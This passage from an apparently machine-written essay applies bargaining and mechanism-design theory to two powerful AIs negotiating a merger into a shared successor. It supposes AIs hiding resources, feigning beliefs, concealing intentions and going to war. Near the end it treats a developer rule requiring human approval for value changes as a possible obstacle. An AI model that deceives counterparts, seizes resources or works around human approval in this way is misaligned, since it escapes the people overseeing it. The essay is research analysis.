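The efficient mechanism is a lottery in which A gets the cluster and all 100 units with probability 0.6, and B gets them with probability 0.4. Suppose A's θ is 0.5 and B's is 0.8.

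| | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1.5 × 60 = 90 | 40 |
| Lottery | 0.6 × 1.5 × 100 = 90 | 0.4 × 1.8 × 100 = 72 |

A does equally well and B does much better, and this holds for any values of θ above zero. The AIs don't report anything, so they can't gain by lying. Hiding energy doesn't help them either. If A concealed 20 of its 60 units, its chance of winning would fall to 50%, and it would expect 85 instead of 90.

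The lottery is efficient because energy is always more useful alongside the cluster, and dividing the energy between the AIs would separate some of it from the cluster. A coin flip for total control usually wastes opportunities for compromise, but here it is the best the AIs can do.

Garratt and Pycia's general result requires the item to be a *normal good*, meaning that the more money a party has, the more it would pay for the item. This creates a new source of gains from trade. Suppose Erika and Peter have the same tastes and are about equally well off, counting her piano as part of her wealth. She could give him a small chance of getting the piano, and he could pay her if he doesn't get it. Because the piano is a normal good, he is willing to pay more for that chance than she needs as compensation. If the amount each would pay for the piano didn't depend on wealth, they would gain nothing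 from such a contract, since the piano would be worth the same to both.

The 2015 draft assumes diminishing returns to money and a technical condition, broadly that private information affects a party's desire for the item more than its desire for money. It proves that, for every initial division of money except one, efficient trade is possible if the parties' private information is limited enough.

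The proof in Garratt and Pycia's 2014 draft shows why limited private information helps. Whatever the parties' exact types are, the seller should keep the item if she has much more money than the buyer, and sell it on fixed terms if she has much less, so neither party has to report a type. Between these extremes, the parties need a lottery whose odds depend on their reports, and Garratt and Pycia show how to choose the odds so that both are honest.

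The original theorem therefore remains relevant. As the value of money becomes closer to constant, the amount of private information compatible with an efficient deal shrinks towards zero. Honesty is also generally the best strategy only on average. The 2023 version reports that two parties could trade efficiently despite substantial private information if their attitudes to risk and wealth matched empirical estimates. But those estimates describe people, and an AI's attitudes could be very different.

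### Would AIs have the right preferences?

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, and can turn any resource into paperclips at a constant rate, fits Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption well, because a unit of energy is worth the same to it however much it has. Garratt and Pycia's result would be more relevant if the AI needed energy to use a cluster, because it would then give up more energy for a cluster when it had energy to spare.

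Risk aversion might also help. Garratt and Pycia note that the split-the-difference game becomes efficient as the parties' risk aversion grows without limit. *Ex-post constrained-efficient bilateral trade with risk-averse traders* finds a similar result for certain simple mechanisms in which honesty is best whatever the other party reports. A cautious seller has less reason to ask for a high price, because she would rather make a smaller profit than risk losing the sale. But full efficiency in these results requires infinite risk aversion.

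More moderate diminishing returns can still make a large difference when the private information is about strength. The strong AI that refused an equal split earlier had a 65% chance of winning a war, and valued half the prize at half as much as all of it. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of its share, a war that destroyed nothing would be worth 0.65 to a strong AI, because it would get everything or nothing, but half the prize would be worth 0.71. Even two strong AIs would therefore accept an equal split. If returns diminished more slowly, so that a share x was worth x to the power 0.8, half the prize would be worth only 0.57, and a strong AI would refuse it unless war destroyed enough of the prize.

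## What if the AIs disagree about the facts or cannot bind themselves?

Correlated types, many issues and diminishing returns can each make a merger easier than the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem suggests. But the theorem also assumes that both AIs know how likely each possible type is, and that whatever mechanism they choose takes effect exactly as written. A merger can be harder if either assumption fails. The successor described so far also has fixed weights, which suit two AIs only if they agree about how the world works.

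### A successor that settles bets

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

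If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proves that no robot with fixed weights can match this, because under any such weights either Alice or Bob, or both, will expect 20 or less.

The reason is that a good policy for both AIs maximises αE_A[U_A] + (1−α)E_B[U_B], where each AI's expected utility uses that AI's own beliefs. Let P_A(o) and P_B(o) be the probabilities that A and B assign in advance to the successor observing o. The part of the total that depends on what the successor does after observing o is

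αP_A(o)·E_A[U_A | o] + (1−α)P_B(o)·E_B[U_B | o].

The successor can maximise this part separately for each observation. Once it has seen o, it therefore acts as if A's weight were

α(o) = αP_A(o) / (αP_A(o) + (1−α)P_B(o)).

So the successor gives more weight to the goals of whichever AI better predicted what the successor observes. (If the successor's actions affect what it observes, the probabilities are conditional on those actions.) When the AIs have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weight stays at α, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

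Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the successor surveys two star clusters for iron. A thinks each survey has an 80% chance of finding iron, B thinks the chance is 40%, and both treat the surveys as independent.

| What the successor has found | A's weight before rescaling | B's weight before rescaling | A's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Iron in the first cluster | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 67% |
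| Iron in the first, none in the second | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 40% |
| Iron in both | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 80% |

Each AI expects to gain from this arrangement because, by its own beliefs, it will have 64% of the weight on average after two surveys.

The AIs can't both be right, and the one that is wrong may lose almost all its weight. If the successor surveys 20 clusters and finds iron in eight of them, as B would expect, A's share of the weight falls to about 0.05%. A accepted this risk because it thought there was only about a one in 10,000 chance of so few finds. After the survey, A would want to leave the deal, so the successor must already control A's resources by then.

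Shifting weights help only when the AIs disagree about something the successor will observe. They don't help when the AIs disagree about who would win a war, because a merger prevents the war that would settle the bet. The AIs could bet on a simulated war instead, but only if both trusted the simulation.

### Lying about beliefs

Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. He calls this assumption critical and leaves open how to make the parties report their beliefs honestly.

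The cake example shows why they might not. Suppose Alice claims to think red and green are equally likely, and the robot starts with equal weights. If it sees red, the ratio of her weight to Bob's becomes 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets the whole cake. If it sees green, the ratio becomes 0.5 to 0.9, which is too even for Bob to get everything, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. By his, Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18.

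| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 18, Bob 29 |
| **Alice claims 50%** | Alice 29, Bob 18 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by pretending to be unsure, whatever the other does. If both pretend, the robot always splits the cake and they lose the whole benefit of the bet. Bob could reject a deal that gives him only 18 and ask for a higher starting weight, but he would then be bargaining based on Alice's false report.

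An AI could also bet on something it already knows. If A has secretly surveyed a cluster and found iron, it can present this as a confident guess. B should therefore treat A's confidence as evidence, and may refuse to bet. Critch suggests a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information. He also suggests each party could state its beliefs as a function of the other's, and a procedure could look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both functions, but there may be several such pairs.

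Conditional disclosure could solve both problems if the AIs' beliefs were as easy to inspect as their values.

### When the mechanism has the wrong probabilities

The AIs may also disagree about each other's preferences. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that everyone knows what probabilities each party assigns to the others' preferences. He thought the field would progress by relying less and less on such common knowledge.

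D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments for the sale of Erika's piano show how much can depend on it. If Peter reports a value of r, he pays r²/2, which is the right charge if Erika's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Now suppose Peter thinks that her value tends to be higher, with probability t² of being below t. He then expects to get the piano with probability r², so his expected gain, apart from amounts he can't influence, is

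br² − r²/2 = r²(b − 1/2).

He does best to report 1 if the piano is worth more than 1/2 to him, and 0 if it is worth less. A fairly modest difference in beliefs has led him to make an extreme claim instead of an honest report.

The table shows the share of the possible gain from trade that Erika and Peter capture if Erika remains honest and Peter's value is evenly spread. It compares this with the share they capture at a fixed price of 1/2, which either can accept or refuse.

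| Erika's true distribution | Payments based on even spread | Fixed price of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, so Peter is wrong | 75% | 75% |
| As Peter believes | 50% | 62.5% |

With correct, shared beliefs, the payments would have captured the whole gain.

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked in *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005) which rules would work whatever the parties believe about each other. They proved that a rule assigning a single outcome, including payments, to each combination of true values works under all such beliefs only if honesty is best for each party whatever the others' values are, as long as the others are honest. When each party's utility depends only on its own private information, this condition is the same as strategy-proofness.

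The theorems about strategy-proof rules therefore still apply to two AIs with private values and unknown beliefs, even if honesty only has to be each AI's best strategy on average. For the sale of a single item, essentially the only rules left are fixed prices, so with evenly spread values, the most the AIs can expect to achieve falls from 84% of the possible gain to 75%.

Bergemann and Morris's test is very demanding because it includes beliefs that no sensible AI would hold. Two AIs that had studied each other for a long time might rule out most of these beliefs, but two from different galaxies might not be able to.

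### Who builds the successor?

Mechanism design implicitly relies on the designer's ability to commit (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024, *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*). A government that runs an auction can promise to sell to the highest bidder, and courts can hold it to that promise. Two AIs have no government above them, so they have to create their own way to enforce an agreement.

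If the AIs build their successor together, each can check the parts, but this works best when they are about equally capable. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about worlds with several powerful AIs, warns that even a local blind spot could let one AI hide its intentions from another. An AI could also secretly change something in its surroundings before making its workings easy to read.

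The essay considers building an arbitrator, a much more capable system with no goals of its own that would judge whether each AI intended to keep its promises. If several AIs of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that none had biased it. But greater capability might not be enough to read another mind, since people still can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons. Running the arbitrator could also take more resources than the AIs would gain from using it.

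Another proposal relies on chains of trust, which require a third party. If AI A shares many components with C, and AI B has a long history with C, then A and B could verify agreements through C even though they can't read each other.

### When power shifts before the handover

Building a successor takes time, and one of the AIs may grow stronger in the meantime. Fearon's commitment problem then arises even if each AI knows everything about the other.

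Suppose each AI now has a 50% chance of winning a war, but A's new factories will raise its chance to 80% before the successor is ready. Only a tenth of the resources at stake become available before then. A war at any time would do each side damage equivalent to a tenth of the resources that remained.

If B attacks now, it expects 50% − 10% = 40% of the total. If it waits, A could give it at most the 10% of the total that becomes available in the meantime. But A, by then stronger, could abandon the agreement and offer B only what B would expect from a later war, which is 20% − 10% = 10% of the rest. B would end up with 10% + 9% = 19% of the total, so it attacks now. Both AIs expect 40% from this war, although each would get 50% from an equal merger that neither could leave.

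A benefits from making its promise credible. It could stop building the factories, or put them under joint control first. A fast handover would also help, since A would have less time to grow. The problem is worst when an AI's growing advantage comes from something it can't hand over, such as a better understanding of how to fight.

### Two fair rules and a war

Two AIs that could bind themselves perfectly would still have to choose a mechanism, and they might commit to different ones. In the original cluster example, A expects 40 points from a war and B expects 20. Suppose both now know all the relevant values and odds and can use lotteries to divide the clusters.

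A favours a rule that gives both AIs the same gain over their fallbacks. Under this rule, A would get 83.3 points and B 63.3, a gain of 43.3 each. B favours the economist John Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two gains and would give A 72.5 points and B 85. Both rules are efficient, and each AI can defend its choice as fair. But if A builds a system that accepts only equal gains and B builds one that accepts only Nash's rule, they go to war and get their fallbacks, 40 points for A and 20 for B.

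Each AI has tried to commit first so that its rival would have to adapt, though neither has lied or made a mistake about the other's values. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verification takes time, both may commit before either sees what the other has done.

An AI could promise to lower its demand if its rival had made an incompatible one. But the rival could exploit this promise by demanding more, so the AI might prefer a commitment it can't revoke.

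Readable code doesn't remove this danger. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. One prefers the first slot, the other prefers the second, and both would accept a third. Each thinks its rival will probably submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives in to a completely stubborn opponent, so each submits a stubborn program and there is no meeting. Like visible toughness, transparency may even encourage aggressive commitments, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

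### Making failure less destructive

If two AIs can't agree on a rule, they might still agree to make disagreement less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained without it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. If both representatives demand it, the countries' armies fight and each country gets a payoff of −3. If only one does, that representative's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each country gets 1.

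A compromise may be impossible because each country expects the other to back down. Each then expects to get 2, and no agreement can give them both that much. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that a country might pretend to expect this in order to strengthen its position.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution doesn't require the countries to agree on what would happen. Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives face the same choices and incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the real result is worth 1 to each country instead of −3.

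The representatives must keep treating a clash as a disaster. If they acted on the knowledge that it was harmless, both would have more reason to demand the desert.

Two AIs could use the same method by delegating their negotiation to new agents, or by rewriting themselves. The surrogate goals described earlier work in a similar way. But the method has several requirements:

- The instructions must be binding, and each side's must depend on the other's. Otherwise, one AI could prepare for a real war while its rival prepared for a harmless one.
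- The representatives must play games with the same structure in the same way, even when the actions have different names.
- Each AI must be able to verify that its rival's representative really has the preferences it is supposed to have.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, try to avoid having to inspect a representative's preferences. In their *token games*, the parties first promise to carry out a particular real outcome for each combination of moves, then write their moves on paper and reveal them together. An observer can check afterwards whether they kept their promise.

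This method is less useful for a dispute over a merger. Suppose each AI can insist on its own terms or yield, and both outcomes in which only one insists are efficient. To preserve the AIs' incentives, a token game can only replace each AI's utility u with m·u + b, where m is positive. It can't improve either efficient outcome for one AI without making it worse for the other, so both AIs' utilities must stay the same in both outcomes. A linear formula that leaves two different values unchanged leaves every value unchanged, including the utility of war.

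Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) show that side payments between the players make safe improvements possible in more games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the game's result, such improvements exist in almost any game where the players aren't just competing over a fixed total. But two merging AIs may have no currency for side payments and no outsider to buy the contract.

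### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé propose programs that keep their original demands but try to renegotiate if those demands conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to two agents bargaining over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its values, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiating programs make the same demands, but if these clash, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. Neither agent gives up any bargaining power, and both avoid the worst outcome.

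The AIs might disagree about what to renegotiate to, which would bring back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule selects an efficient outcome from the overlap. They show that, under certain assumptions, each party is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee each party at least the payoff of its own least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example, both assistants get at least the value of the third slot.

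An AI can safely offer these outcomes because they leave its rival no better off than giving in completely would. The rival therefore has no reason to become more aggressive to reach them.

The guarantee is weak for a merger. In the cluster example, A's least favourite efficient outcome is for B to get all three clusters, which is worth 0 points to A. An ordinary war is worth 40 to A, so the guarantee doesn't prevent it. The guarantee would help only if war were so destructive that A would rather surrender everything, as with a doomsday device.

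The result also assumes that each AI can read exactly how its rival's program would respond to other programs, and that it doesn't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. According to the Center's agenda, one of the paper's algorithms needs changing because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The paper's model also assumes that both parties fully know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't show how two AIs could make an efficient deal when their values are private.

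Less destructive conflict may also tempt an AI to demand more. An AI that would ask for half of the successor when failure meant war might ask for 60% when failure meant only a simulated war. Its rival would then have a reason to reject the arrangement. To prevent this, the agenda suggests that each AI's demands should be the same as if its rival had not taken part. It also describes a stricter condition, that they should be the same as if the AI had known in advance that its rival would not take part. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

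The Center expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but it worries that the AIs or their developers might accidentally rule these improvements out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An AI that had already made an irrevocable demand might also be unable to adopt one, however well it later understood the alternatives.
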